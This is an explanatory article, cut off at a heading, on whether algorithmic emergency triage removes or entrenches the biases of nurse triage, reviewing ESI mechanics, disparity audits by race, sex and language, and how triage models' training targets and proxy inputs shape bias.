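# Does Algorithmic Triage Remove or Entrench the Biases of Human Triage?

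## How emergency triage works and what counts as bias in it

Triage means sorting arriving patients by how urgently they need care. Emergency departments need it because patients often arrive faster than clinicians can see them. People in the United States made more than 143 million emergency visits in 2018. A nurse usually does the sorting within minutes of arrival, before anyone has made a diagnosis. Researchers have reported since at least the early 2000s that nurses sort some groups of patients less accurately than others. More recently, hospitals have begun giving nurses software that also scores patients. Whether this software removes or entrenches the errors that affect particular groups depends on how people build and use it.

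### One arrival

The standard triage procedure in the United States is the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent) that two emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, devised in 1998. The Emergency Nurses Association, a professional body that has owned the scale since 2019, reports in its *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) that 94% of US emergency departments use it. The association's *List of updates to ESI Handbook* (2025) changes only wording and symbols.

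One of the handbook's teaching cases is a 57-year-old who has had a cough for several days and reports having had a fever the night before. The nurse hears the complaint, looks at the patient, and answers four questions in a fixed order.

1. Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention immediately, such as help with breathing or emergency drugs? If so, the level is 1. A patient who can describe a cough almost certainly does not.
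2. Is this a high-risk situation? New confusion, lethargy or disorientation counts, and so does severe pain or distress. If the answer is yes, the level is 2.
3. How many kinds of resources will staff need before they can decide to admit the patient or send the patient home? The nurse counts kinds, not individual tests, so two blood tests are one resource while a blood test and an X-ray are two. A prescription counts as none. No resources means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3. The patient with the cough will probably need blood tests and a chest X-ray, which points to level 3.
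4. Are the vital signs outside the limits? For adults these are a heart rate above 100 beats a minute, more than 20 breaths a minute, or a blood oxygen saturation below 92%. If any one is, the nurse reconsiders and may move the patient up to level 2.

The patient with the cough turns out to be breathing 26 times a minute with an oxygen saturation of 90%, so the nurse should assign level 2.

According to *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a patient's triage category affects when a clinician sees them, what type of room they get, and whether the clinician is a physician, a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant. Some other scales also recommend a maximum wait for each category. The Australasian Triage Scale, which a teaching hospital in Nepal used during the study *Factors Associated With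 Prolonged Emergency Department (ED) Length of Stay (LOS)*, recommends no wait for category 1 and at most 10, 30, 60 and 120 minutes for categories 2 to 5. The ESI has no such limits, so a level 3 patient's wait depends on which other patients are there.

### Where judgment enters

The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) is already an algorithm, and its owners call it one. A nurse applies it by hand, and several steps depend on the nurse's judgment.

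The border between levels 2 and 3 matters most because so many patients are close to it. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Northern California hospitals run by Kaiser Permanente, a large health system. Nurses had assigned 61% of those visits to level 3.

A patient can be moved up to level 2 because the nurse considers the situation high-risk or because of the patient's vital signs. The handbook's examples of high risk include chest pain that might come from the heart, signs of a stroke, and fever in someone on chemotherapy, and some of these are easier to recognize than others. Pain is harder still to judge. A patient who rates pain at 7 out of 10 or more can be considered for level 2 but doesn't automatically qualify. Someone with a broken bone and a pain score of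 10 can wait, with ice and painkillers, while someone in a sickle cell crisis or with a kidney stone should not. The nurse has to check the patient's report against what they observe, which leaves room for believing one patient more readily than another. Research cited by the Emergency Nurses Association found that nurses were about 43% accurate in judging whether a situation was high-risk.

Nurses also have to interpret the vital-sign limits, though these look more mechanical. In the handbook, a 34-year-old with abdominal pain and a heart rate of 102 stays at level 3 because everything else is normal. A 72-year-old with advanced lung disease and an infected cat bite has an oxygen saturation of 91%, which is usual for her, and her fast pulse and breathing could also come from her lung disease. She should still go up to level 2 because she takes steroids that can mask a serious infection.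 Drugs that slow the heart, such as beta blockers, can also keep a sick patient's pulse under the limit.

Two careful nurses can therefore follow the same steps and assign the patient different levels. The association warns that racial, age and gender bias can lead nurses to overlook critical cues at these points. It also describes a different source of error, in which colleagues press the triage nurse to lower a patient's level to suit the number of free beds when the department is full.

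### The kinds of software

The simplest software consists of coded rules, which clinicians wrote in advance and which give the same answer whoever enters the data. One well-known set is the National Early Warning Score (NEWS). According to *Comparing the prehospital NEWS with in-hospital ESI in predicting 30-day severe outcomes*, it adds points for abnormal blood pressure, pulse, breathing rate, temperature, oxygen saturation and level of alertness. A total of 0 to 4 means low risk, 5 or 6 medium, and 7 or more high. The patient with the cough would get 3 points for breathing, 3 for saturation, 1 for pulse and 1 for temperature, for a total of 8 before anyone had measured blood pressure. Only the judgment of alertness depends on someone's impression of the patient. But the score cannot take account of a cat bite or a course of steroids.

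Machine-learning triage support replaces the hand-written points with a statistical model. Developers choose a training target (the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict) and fit the model to records of past visits. The Kaiser Permanente team behind the AHRQ project is using more than six million visits to predict critical illness, hospital admission, and suitability for the "fast track", an area for quick treatment of minor problems. Besides the complaint and vital signs, such a model can use earlier diagnoses, medications, housing status and past hospital stays, which a nurse rarely has time to look up. TriageGO, which staff at several Johns Hopkins hospitals use, is a tool of this type. It is decision support, meaning software that makes recommendations while a clinician decides. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department*,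 the nurse still assigns the level.

Sepsis alerts cover one condition, a life-threatening response to infection, and keep running after triage. The software recalculates a patient's risk as new vital signs and laboratory results enter the record, and notifies staff when the score passes a threshold. Some alerts use coded rules and others a fitted model, but someone has to choose the threshold in both cases. A lower threshold catches more patients with sepsis but also interrupts staff more often for patients without it.

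Language models are the newest addition. Triage nurses record much of what they learn in a note of a few sentences rather than as numbers. A language model, trained on very large quantities of text, can take that note as input and suggest a triage level, with reasons. *Evaluating Large Language Model‐Assisted Emergency Triage*, an early test, compared the levels given by OpenAI's GPT-4 with those given by medical experts. A note contains the nurse's impressions as well as facts, which may matter a great deal for bias. The Emergency Nurses Association lists patients whom staff describe as "difficult" among those particularly exposed to bias in triage.

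### Errors, disparities and bias

Undertriage means giving a patient a less urgent level than their condition warrants, and overtriage means giving a more urgent one. Identifying either error requires knowing which level the condition warranted, but Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* that there is no generally accepted standard for this.

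Researchers have used several substitutes for a known correct triage level. Sax and colleagues used what happened later in the visit. They counted a level 3 patient as undertriaged if the patient went on to need a ventilator or intensive care, and as overtriaged if the patient used fewer than two resources. Grossmann, Zumbrunn and colleagues (2014), in *Undertriage in Older Emergency Department Patients*, had two triage experts agree on the right level afterwards. In a Brazilian hospital, Hinson, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, compared the nurse's level with one that the treating physician entered at the end of the visit.

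None of these is neutral. Experts reviewing a chart see only what someone wrote in it. Later events include sudden deterioration no nurse could have foreseen, and they also depend on how much care clinicians chose to give. If clinicians are less likely to send patients from one group to intensive care, the records will make that group look healthier than it is.

Sensitivity is the share of truly ill patients whom a nurse or tool flags as urgent. Wandl and colleagues pooled earlier studies of the ESI and found a sensitivity of about 82%, counting patients as critically ill if they died soon after triage or were admitted to intensive care. Sax and colleagues used their list of interventions instead and found 66%. The different definitions probably account for some of the gap, though the hospitals and patients differed too.

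Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are truly ill. In the Kaiser hospitals it was 3.3%, a low figure that largely reflects how rare critical illness is and how broad level 2 is meant to be.

Calibration applies to tools that give a percentage. A tool is well calibrated if about 20% of the patients it scores at 20% fall ill. If 30% of the women with that score fall ill but only 20% of the men do, the score understates the risk for women. When illness is more common in one group than another, a tool generally cannot equalize all of these measures at once.

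A disparity is a measured difference between groups in scores, errors, waits or outcomes, whatever its cause. Bias here means the part of a disparity that comes from judging, measuring or recording equally ill patients differently.

### A worked example

Suppose Groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, 50 of them critically ill. Nurses rate 40 of the critically ill patients as urgent in Group A and 35 in Group B. Sensitivity is 80% in Group A and 70% in Group B, and nurses have undertriaged 10 critically ill patients in Group A and 15 in Group B. If nurses also rate 160 of the less ill patients in each group as urgent, the positive predictive value is 20% in Group A (40 of 200) and about 18% in Group B (35 of 195). An auditor who looked only at positive predictive value might see little wrong.

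The ten-point gap in sensitivity is a disparity, but it might not hold up in a larger sample. With only 50 ill patients in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 17 points, so the true gap could lie anywhere from 27 points against Group B to 7 points in its favor. With fifty times as many patients and the same percentages, the margin would be two to three points. This is one reason serious studies of triage use hundreds of thousands of visits or more.

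If the gap is real, nurses may be giving Group B patients lower levels than Group A patients with the same illness, complaint and vital signs, which would be bias in the plainest sense. But the same figures can arise when nurses judge both groups alike. For example, nurses might catch 90% of the critical illnesses that are obvious at the front desk and 40% of the hidden ones in both groups. If Group A has 40 obvious and 10 hidden cases, nurses catch 36 and 4, for a total of 40. If Group B has 30 obvious and 20 hidden cases, they catch 27 and 8, for a total of 35. Patients in Group B are worse off, and a hospital ought to care about that, but telling nurses to treat everyone alike would not help because they already do.

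A third explanation is that medical records can make some patients look less sick than they are. Khidir, a researcher quoted in Yale Daily News' *Black, Hispanic and low-income patients deprioritized in YNHH emergency room lines*, gives the example of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. They may struggle to find a regular doctor, so they may arrive at the emergency department with undiagnosed conditions. This is bias on the definition above, since the records describe equally ill patients differently, even though the triage nurse may have done nothing wrong. Undertriage rates also varied threefold among the 21 hospitals that Sax and colleagues studied, so a group that mostly attends those with higher rates will show a gap even if each hospital treats everyone the same.

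Researchers try to rule out such explanations by comparing similar patients. In *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay*, Coggan, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) used data from 389,835 visits to one Boston hospital, matching patients on factors including complaint, reported pain, vital signs, and time and manner of arrival. Black, Asian and Hispanic patients were still less likely than White patients to receive level 1 or 2. This makes innocent explanations harder to sustain but does not exclude them, because the matching was coarse (heart rates from 100 to 150 formed a single band) and the triage comparison did not adjust for patients' eventual diagnoses. The researchers say the causes are not fully understood.

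A tool could narrow a gap like the one between Groups A and B, or it could preserve the gap and perhaps widen it. If the software flagged 8 of the 15 patients whom nurses had missed in Group B and 3 of the 10 in Group A, and the nurses followed the advice, they would catch 43 of 50 in each group. But Coggan and colleagues warn that models may reproduce the disparities in their training data. If developers trained a model to predict the nurses' past triage levels, the 15 patients missed in Group B would be treated as correct examples of people who could wait.

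## Who is misjudged by human triage

In the Kaiser Permanente audit of 5.3 million adult visits over five years, nurses chose the right level about two-thirds of the time. Sax and colleagues judged the level too urgent in 28.9% of visits and not urgent enough in 3.3%, or 176,131 visits. Black patients accounted for a disproportionate share of these undertriaged visits.

### The Kaiser audits

Five million charts were too many to read, so a panel of five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses ranked treatments by how critical they are. Software then found the most critical treatment each patient received, counted the kinds of resources staff used, and compared both with the triage level the nurse assigned. When pairs of panel members reviewed 200 charts without knowing the software's answer, agreement was 96%.

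This definition of undertriage covers very different mistakes. Sax and colleagues call about a third of the cases meaningful, mainly level 3 and 4 patients who went on to need critical treatment. Nurses had put some of these patients at level 4 when they had strokes that needed clot-dissolving drugs. But in nearly 12,000 level 3 cases, the critical treatment was a concentrated sugar solution for low blood sugar, which is urgent but quick to fix.

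Nurses undertriaged 4.0% of visits by Black patients and 3.1% of visits by White patients. After adjustment for age, sex, other illnesses, vital signs, hospital and other factors, Black patients still had an 18.5% higher relative risk of undertriage. Black men had a 41% higher relative risk than White women. Because the model compares patients within the same hospital, the gap cannot come from Black patients attending hospitals with higher error rates.

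Black patients also had a 4.6% higher risk of overtriage, so nurses' triage levels matched Black patients' later care less well in both directions. Prejudice could cause this, but so could nurses having less information because of a thinner medical record or a more hurried conversation.

Hispanic and Asian adults had the same adjusted risk of undertriage as White adults, to within about two percentage points. Kaiser Permanente's *Widely used triage method overestimates severity*, a summary for the public, lists Latino patients among those whom nurses mistriage more often, which is true of the raw percentages but not after adjustment. Patients whose main language was not English had a slightly lower risk than English speakers. Women had a 19% lower risk than men, and people aged 80 or over had a risk about a third lower than people under 30.

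*Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024), by the same research group, repeated the audit for children, using 1,016,816 visits to the same 21 hospitals. Nurses did much worse than they had with adults, choosing the right level in 34.1% of visits, overtriaging 58.5% and undertriaging 7.4%. Black, Asian and Hispanic children all had a higher adjusted risk of undertriage than White children. It is unclear why Hispanic children fared worse than White children in hospitals where Hispanic adults did not. Parents often have to speak for their children, which may matter more when the parent and nurse do not share a language, but the audit did not test this.

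### Less urgent scores, more involved workups

Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage*, examined 249,829 visits to seven emergency departments of Mass General Brigham, a hospital network in the northeastern United States. They included only adults with one of five common complaints: chest pain, shortness of breath, abdominal pain, a fall, or nausea and vomiting. For each complaint, they compared average ESI level and average physician work, measured in the units that US medicine uses to price a physician's effort. More scans and stronger treatment generally mean more units.

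White patients with chest pain had an average triage level of 2.55, Black patients 2.62 and Hispanic patients 2.68. Nearly all these patients were at level 2 or 3, so the 0.07 difference between Black and White patients means that about seven more Black patients in every hundred were assigned level 3 instead of level 2. Level 2 patients get priority for the next bed. Hispanic patients had less urgent average levels than White patients for all five complaints, and Black patients did for all but shortness of breath, where the two averages were identical.

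Black patients with chest pain, however, received about 22% more physician work than White patients. Among patients whom nurses had put at level 3 for shortness of breath, Black patients received about 31% more. We would expect this pattern if nurses had been leaving sicker Black patients at level 3, and Joseph and colleagues take it as a sign that the gap in scores may matter more than it first appears.

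However, a physician may order more tests when a patient's history is hard to get. Joseph and colleagues offer this explanation for people whose main language is not English. These patients had slightly less urgent scores for chest pain and 18% more physician work. The comparison also uses simple averages within each complaint and does not adjust for vital signs.

Age also complicates the comparison. The median White patient was 56, the median Black patient 41 and the median Hispanic patient 35, and older people with chest pain are more likely to have something seriously wrong. Joseph and colleagues reply that earlier studies found nurses undertriaging older patients, but in the Kaiser audit, one of the two studies they cite for this, older adults were less likely to be undertriaged. Their better reply is that most of the gaps remained among patients under 50.

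*Association of Race and Ethnicity With Triage Emergency Severity Index Scores* (Joseph, Landry and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study led by the same physician, covered a single academic hospital. Black and Hispanic patients also got less urgent scores there, but White patients received the more intensive workups. The gap in scores appeared in both studies, while the gap in physician work reversed. That is a reason to be cautious about using physician work to prove that the scores were wrong.

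### Where the nurse has discretion

If nurses' judgment produces the gap, the gap should be widest where judgment matters most. *Racial Differences in Triage for Emergency Department Patients with Subjective Chief Complaints* (Peitzman, Carreras Tartak and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 297,355 adult visits to one urban academic hospital. The hospital did not use the ESI at the time, and nurses followed its own guidelines to send each patient to a low-, middle- or high-acuity area.

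The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and a ratio of 1 means that two groups have the same odds. Overall, Black patients had an odds ratio of 0.76 for going straight to the high-acuity area, compared with White patients of similar age, sex, manner of arrival and eventual destination. This means that if 19% of White patients went straight there, as they did in the study, about 15% of otherwise similar Black patients would. The table gives the odds ratios by complaint, with 95% confidence intervals (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data).

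| Complaint | Visits | Black vs White | Hispanic vs White | Men vs women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 16,171 | 0.77 (0.67–0.88) | 0.88 (0.78–0.99) | 1.55 (1.43–1.68) |
| Shortness of breath | 13,150 | 0.79 (0.68–0.92) | 0.84 (0.72–0.99) | 1.27 (1.18–1.38) |
| Any pain | 73,486 | 0.83 (0.75–0.92) | 0.89 (0.82–0.97) | 1.58 (1.50–1.67) |
| Fever | 4,108 | 1.08 (0.85–1.37) | 1.00 (0.77–1.30) | 1.03 (0.91–1.18) |
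| Low blood pressure | 6,331 | 0.99 (0.70–1.41) | 0.99 (0.76–1.29) | 1.21 (1.04–1.40) |
| Altered mental status | 638 | 1.06 (0.44–2.54) | 1.07 (0.46–2.51) | 1.23 (0.82–1.84) |

The racial gaps appear when a nurse has to take the patient's word for a complaint, but not when the complaint can be measured or observed. All patients who arrived under a stroke alert or with a confirmed major heart attack went to the high-acuity area, regardless of race, because a protocol required it.

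The pattern is persuasive, but the evidence in the lower half of the table is weaker than it looks. The interval for fever is narrow enough to make a gap as large as the one for chest pain unlikely, but the interval for altered mental status is wide enough that the gap could be much larger. *Racial Disparities in Triage Acuity and Time to Provider in Adult Patients* (2026), a newer conference abstract on 854 fever visits to one hospital, contradicts the fever result. It found that Black patients had an odds ratio of 0.6 for being assigned ESI level 2 rather than level 3, after adjustment for temperature, oxygen saturation and blood pressure. The assigned level matters because level 2 patients waited an average of 60 minutes to see a clinician, while level 3 patients waited 130. But the sample is small, and the interval around the model's estimate for a raised heart rate runs from 10 to 354,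 which suggests that the data were too sparse for the model.

Staff at Beth Israel Deaconess, another Boston hospital, had two ways of calling a physician urgently to a patient. They called a "trigger" when the patient met set criteria, such as dangerous vital signs or stroke symptoms. They could also call a "priority assessment", which moved the patient up the queue, simply because someone was worried. *Emergency Department Wait Times for Urgent Evaluation by Race, Ethnicity, and Language* (Carreras Tartak, Grossestreuer and colleagues, 2025) studied 93,728 visits. Compared with White patients, Black patients had an odds ratio of 0.88 for a trigger and 0.72 for a priority assessment. The odds ratio for a priority assessment was 0.78 for Hispanic patients and 0.85 for patients who preferred a language other than English.

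The gap is wider where staff have more latitude, as in Peitzman's hospital, but it persisted under the set criteria. Carreras Tartak and colleagues acknowledge that Black patients may have been less ill on arrival, and they had no data on vital signs or complaints. They did adjust for the ESI level, but this could understate the bias. If nurses had already rated some Black patients as less urgent than they were, comparing patients at the same level would hide part of that bias.

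### Mental health, substance use and language

Nurses can misjudge psychiatric visits when the triage scale gives them little help. The ESI handbook tells nurses to put children at level 2 if they are a danger to themselves or others, and offers little beyond that. Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department for Behavioral Health*, found that nurses in 15 US departments assigned level 2 to 83.5% of children with mental or behavioral symptoms. Of the 74,564 visits they could classify, they counted 57.1% as overtriaged and 8.5% as undertriaged. The overtriage figure is probably too high, because the records did not show which children were at risk of harming themselves, and a child at risk of suicide belongs at level 2 even with normal vital signs.

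The raw rates of undertriage were almost the same for Hispanic children (8.1%), Black children (8.3%) and White children (8.5%), but the adjusted odds were 46% higher for Hispanic children and 28% higher for Black children than for White children. A gap that appears only after adjustment deserves suspicion, but it can be real. Hoffmann and colleagues compared children of similar age and arrival at the same hospital. If Hispanic children mostly attend hospitals that undertriage few children of any group, their overall rate can match that of White children even if they are undertriaged more often within each hospital. Black children also had 17% higher odds of overtriage. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that staff may see Black children as older or more aggressive than they are, but they did not measure staff attitudes.

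*Racial/Ethnic differences in emergency department triage assignment among visits for substance use* (Goldfarb, Dix and colleagues, 2025) uses a national survey of US emergency visits to study adults who came because of drug use. Black patients had 0.47 times the odds of White patients of being assigned level 1 or 2. This is the largest gap in any of the audits, but it rests on the least data. There were only 788 visits, the confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 0.91, and about 35% of patients with drug problems were excluded because they had no recorded triage level. The odds ratio for Hispanic patients was 0.89, with an interval too wide to rule out no gap.

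The results for language are the least consistent. Children whose families preferred Spanish had 31% higher odds of undertriage on psychiatric visits, and here the raw rates differed too (10.4% against 8.3% for English). At Beth Israel Deaconess, patients who preferred another language waited a median of 33 minutes for a physician, against 25 for those who preferred English. Yet at Kaiser, adults with another main language did slightly better than English speakers. Joseph and colleagues point out that an interpreter can take up most of the few minutes a triage nurse has, so nurses cut the interview short or rely on whoever is at hand to interpret. If so, the gap would depend on how quickly a hospital can reach an interpreter, and could vary between hospitals.

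### Judging triage by later care

Most of these audits compare the nurse's triage level with what happened to the patient afterwards. Suppose nurses put 100 equally ill patients from each of two groups at level 3, and physicians then send 30 of the first group to intensive care but only 20 of the second. An auditor who counts intensive care as proof of undertriage will record 30 errors in the first group and 20 in the second, and conclude that nurses served the second group better. But the nurses treated both groups alike, and the second group's triage looks more accurate only because physicians gave its patients less care.

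Differences in admission rates may reflect physicians' habits as well as patients' needs. Sax and colleagues note that emergency physicians can differ twofold in how often they admit patients and how many resources they use. *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (2025) compared children whom nurses had given the same triage level and found that, at levels 2 and 3, hospitals admitted Hispanic and Black children significantly less often than White children. It is at least as plausible that physicians admitted these children less readily as that nurses had overrated their urgency. Hispanic and Black children were also less likely than White children to get level 2 or 3 in the first place, so the second explanation would require nurses to have overrated and underrated them at once.

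Unequal care would distort the Kaiser figures. If Kaiser's physicians treated Black patients less intensively than equally ill White patients, the true excess of undertriage is larger than 18.5%. Some of the excess overtriage is also not real, because the auditors counted a level 2 or 3 patient as overtriaged when staff used fewer than two kinds of resources. If physicians did more for Black patients, as at Mass General Brigham, some of the excess undertriage could be not real. The auditors counted a level 4 patient as undertriaged after a second kind of test, but a level 3 patient only after a critical treatment. Physicians have less room to differ over critical treatments, though they still decide who goes to intensive care.

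Kaiser's auditors found women 19% less likely than men to be undertriaged. Peitzman and colleagues found men more likely than women to go straight to the high-acuity area, with an odds ratio of 1.55 for chest pain. Both findings could be true if men are sicker on average when they arrive and nurses only partly allow for it. They could also both be true if nurses underrate women and physicians then undertreat them, because a woman who doesn't get the critical treatment isn't counted as undertriaged.

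Peitzman and colleagues have a measure that helps a little. Among patients who ended their visit in the high-acuity area, they compared the odds of having started elsewhere. These odds were 47% higher for Black patients and 27% higher for Hispanic patients than for White patients, and 9% lower for men than for women. So nurses had underrated women more often than men, judged by their colleagues' decisions later the same day. This measure also depends on later decisions, and it misses patients who should have been moved up but weren't. If staff were slow to move Black patients, the true gap between Black and White patients would be larger.

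Both Kaiser studies and the study by Hoffmann and colleagues excluded patients who left before a clinician saw them. Patients assigned too low an urgency level wait longer and have more reason to leave. If this happens more often in one group, the audits leave out that group's worst errors.

Auditors can measure triage errors in ways that depend less on physicians' decisions. Hoffmann and colleagues used the first vital signs, the first pain score and a measure of alertness alongside later treatment. However, they counted a level 3 child with a pain score of 7 as undertriaged, even though the handbook lets the nurse decide whether such a child needs a more urgent level. The Kaiser study *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* started with patients whose final diagnosis was a brain hemorrhage, a torn aorta or a major heart attack, then checked what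 level the nurse had assigned. Few would dispute that these patients needed urgent care, but this method still depends on physicians, because one has to order the scan that finds the hemorrhage.

Matching patients on their records can't account for everything a triage nurse sees. The nurse sees whether someone is gray and sweating or can't finish a sentence, but databases usually don't record this. If White patients with chest pain looked sicker on average than Black patients with the same pulse and blood pressure, even a perfect match on the recorded numbers would show a racial gap in triage that was not bias. Researchers can't rule this out from records alone, however many they have.

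### The same illness with a different face

Experiments can rule out differences in illness as an explanation, because the researchers decide how ill the patient is. In the French study *Do emergency medicine health care workers rate triage level of chest pain* (2024), 1,563 emergency physicians, trainee physicians and nurses each read the same case of chest pain in a triage area, with a picture of the patient chosen at random from a set of eight. Only the picture varied, showing a man or a woman of White, Black, North African or southeast Asian appearance.

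Respondents gave one of the two most urgent priorities to 62% of the men and 49% of the women, and to 58% of the White patients and 47% of the Black patients. In this study, differences in illness, medical records or hospitals cannot explain the 11-point gap between White and Black patients (interval 4 to 18). The rates for patients of southeast Asian appearance (55%) and North African appearance (61%) did not differ reliably from the rate for White patients. The sex gap is a little harder to interpret, because a middle-aged man with chest pain is more likely than a woman of the same age to be having a heart attack, and some respondents may have taken that into account. Only 39% of respondents were nurses, and assigning a priority to a picture is different from managing a waiting room.

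*Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026), a conference abstract, describes an American experiment that came closer to real triage and found a weaker result. Researchers filmed four triage cases, each with a White, a Black and a Hispanic actor, and showed nurses one version of each. The correct triage levels came from the ESI handbook, so they did not depend on later care. Nurses undertriaged 18% of the White patients, 22% of the Black patients and 24% of the Hispanic patients.

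After adjustment, the odds ratio for undertriage was 1.68 for Hispanic patients (interval 1.002 to 2.82) and 1.53 for Black patients (interval 0.91 to 2.56). Only the first is statistically significant by the usual convention, but the two estimates are nearly the same and both are imprecise, so they don't show that nurses were biased against Hispanic patients and fair to Black patients. Only 191 of 805 invited nurses took part, and they completed 721 cases. They sent patients of all three groups to similar places in the department, but thought Hispanic patients were less likely to need admission.

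A third approach uses real patients but has a model stand in for the nurses. In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on triage records from Bordeaux University Hospital until it matched nurses' recorded levels about as well as two human experts usually match each other. They then ran a flip test, in which a second language model rewrote each note with only the patient's sex reversed, and checked whether the first model's answer changed.

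The female version of a patient was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to get a less urgent level. With records from a US database, the gap was 2.2 points. It disappeared when the researchers removed all signs of sex from the records and retrained the model. These effects are small, as the researchers say, averaging about a hundredth of a level in Bordeaux. In the US data, the model changed its answer for 28% of patients when their sex was changed, but most of these changes cancelled out, so much of the effect of a patient's sex looks like noise.

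The flip test may also miss the larger part of the problem, because the nurse wrote the note after meeting the patient. If the nurse doubted a woman's account of her pain, the note may already describe a milder complaint, and changing "she" to "he" would not correct that.

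## What a triage model is trained to predict

Hospitals cannot record how urgent a patient's condition was, so developers choose a training target from what hospitals do record, such as the nurse's triage level, admission, intensive care or the cost of treatment. Every common target depends on what clinicians did as well as on how ill the patient was, so the choice of target determines which past decisions the model will reproduce.

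### The nurse's own score

The triage level is the easiest target to get, because hospitals have one for nearly every visit. Whether a model trained on it copies the nurses' errors depends on the other information the model has.

Suppose Groups A and B each have 1,000 patients and are equally ill. Nurses assign level 2 to 300 patients in Group A (30%) and 240 in Group B (24%). A developer trains a model on these visits using only complaints and vital signs, which are distributed identically in the two groups. Half the past patients with any given complaint and vital signs came from each group, so the model learns the average of the two groups' rates. It recommends level 2 for about 27% of each group, which removes the six-point gap even though the model was trained on the nurses' unequal decisions.

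The model can close the gap between the groups and still undertriage as many patients as the nurses did. If 30% was the correct rate for both groups, the nurses undertriaged 60 patients, all in Group B, and the model undertriages 30 in each group.

Now the developer adds the patient's neighborhood. Say 80% of Group A and 20% of Group B live on the north side of the city, and living there has no effect on illness. North-side patients got level 2 more often in the past (28.8% against 25.2%) because most of them belong to Group A. The model uses that difference and recommends level 2 for about 28.1% of Group A and 25.9% of Group B, which restores 2.2 points of the original six-point gap. When the two groups' proportions mirror each other, as they do here, the restored share of the gap is the square of the difference between them, or (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.36. If the split were 95% and 5%, the share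 would be 0.81. Several weak proxies together can restore as much of the gap as one strong proxy.

Triage records contain many such inputs. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) lists insurance, earlier emergency visits, access to primary care and unstable housing as inputs that can help predict a patient's course but can also encode unequal treatment. Removing proxies can work, as Guerra-Adames and colleagues found when they removed the signs of a patient's sex.

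Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that adding inputs often fails to improve a model when its target is only a stand-in for what matters, such as arrests in place of crimes. Developers are usually reluctant to discard inputs because they expect more information to give better predictions. The paper argues that they should drop an input if, after accounting for the other inputs, it is associated with the target in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Suppose that people who visit the emergency department often are sicker than average, but that nurses have grown skeptical of them and give them lower-priority levels. A model trained on nurses' levels would give these patients lower priority because of their earlier visits, and would rank patients better without that input. However, applying the rule requires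 some knowledge of the true outcome, which the developer lacked in the first place.

### A score that clinicians have corrected

A developer can also have experts correct the nurses' levels before training. Ivanov, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning*, did this for KATE, a commercial model from Mednition. They had 147,052 usable visits to two US hospitals. They first trained a model on the nurses' levels, then had an emergency nurse and two emergency physicians review 19,652 records where the model and the nurse disagreed. The clinicians changed the level in 11,682. Nurses had put 10,510 of the reviewed patients at level 3, and the clinicians moved 4,991 of these up to level 2. The team then trained KATE on the reviewed records and the remaining records, which kept the nurses' levels.

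To test KATE, three clinicians independently assigned levels to a random sample of 800 records, using only what was known at triage, and then settled their disagreements. They discarded 71 records, mostly for poor documentation or lack of consensus. On the remaining 729, KATE matched the agreed level 75.9% of the time, while the hospitals' nurses matched it 59.8%. The clinicians' initial levels matched it 75.3% of the time on average. Ivanov and colleagues also tested a version they had trained only on the nurses' levels.

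| Agreed level | Patients | Nurses | Model trained on nurses' levels | KATE, with corrected levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 145 | 41.4% | 68.3% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 277 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 82.7% |
| 4 | 210 | 67.6% | 75.7% | 75.7% |
| 5 | 92 | 22.8% | 33.7% | 50.0% |
| All (including five at level 1) | 729 | 59.8% | 71.1% | 75.9% |

The more surprising result is that the model trained on nurses' uncorrected levels was more accurate than the nurses. This is probably because many errors are haphazard, caused by things like fatigue or a full waiting room, and largely cancel out over 147,000 visits. Errors that most nurses make in the same direction do not cancel out. Correcting the levels added almost 12 points at level 2, which suggests that nurses commonly put certain level 2 patients at level 3.

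KATE also cut undertriage, from 19.8% to 9.7%, so expert correction appears to improve on the nurse's score. But this study can't show whether it narrows gaps between groups. Ivanov and colleagues write that KATE mitigates racial and social biases, but they give no results by race. They left race, socioeconomic status and geography out of the inputs, which helps only to the extent that other inputs don't act as proxies for them. They kept sex, so a model trained on their data could still have learned to rate women as less urgent than men with the same complaint.

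The method of choosing records for review could also have missed the bias that matters most here. If nurses consistently underrated one group and the first model learned to do the same, the model and the nurse would agree on those patients, so no clinician would review their records. The clinicians also read only what a nurse had written down.

The study compares groups only by age. KATE was less accurate for children (67.1%) than for adults (78.5%), but more accurate than the nurses for both groups. It identified four of the 14 children who belonged at level 2, the same number as the nurses. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that 14 children are far too few to establish a rate.

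Mednition paid for the study and employed or contracted every author except one. The contractors included Lisa Wolf of the Emergency Nurses Association, which owns the triage scale. The study's clinicians supplied both the corrected triage levels for training and the answers for the test, so KATE's accuracy partly measures how well it learned this team's reading of the handbook. These facts don't make the results wrong, but a test by people with no stake in the product, at hospitals that did not supply the training data, would be stronger evidence.

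### Hospital admission

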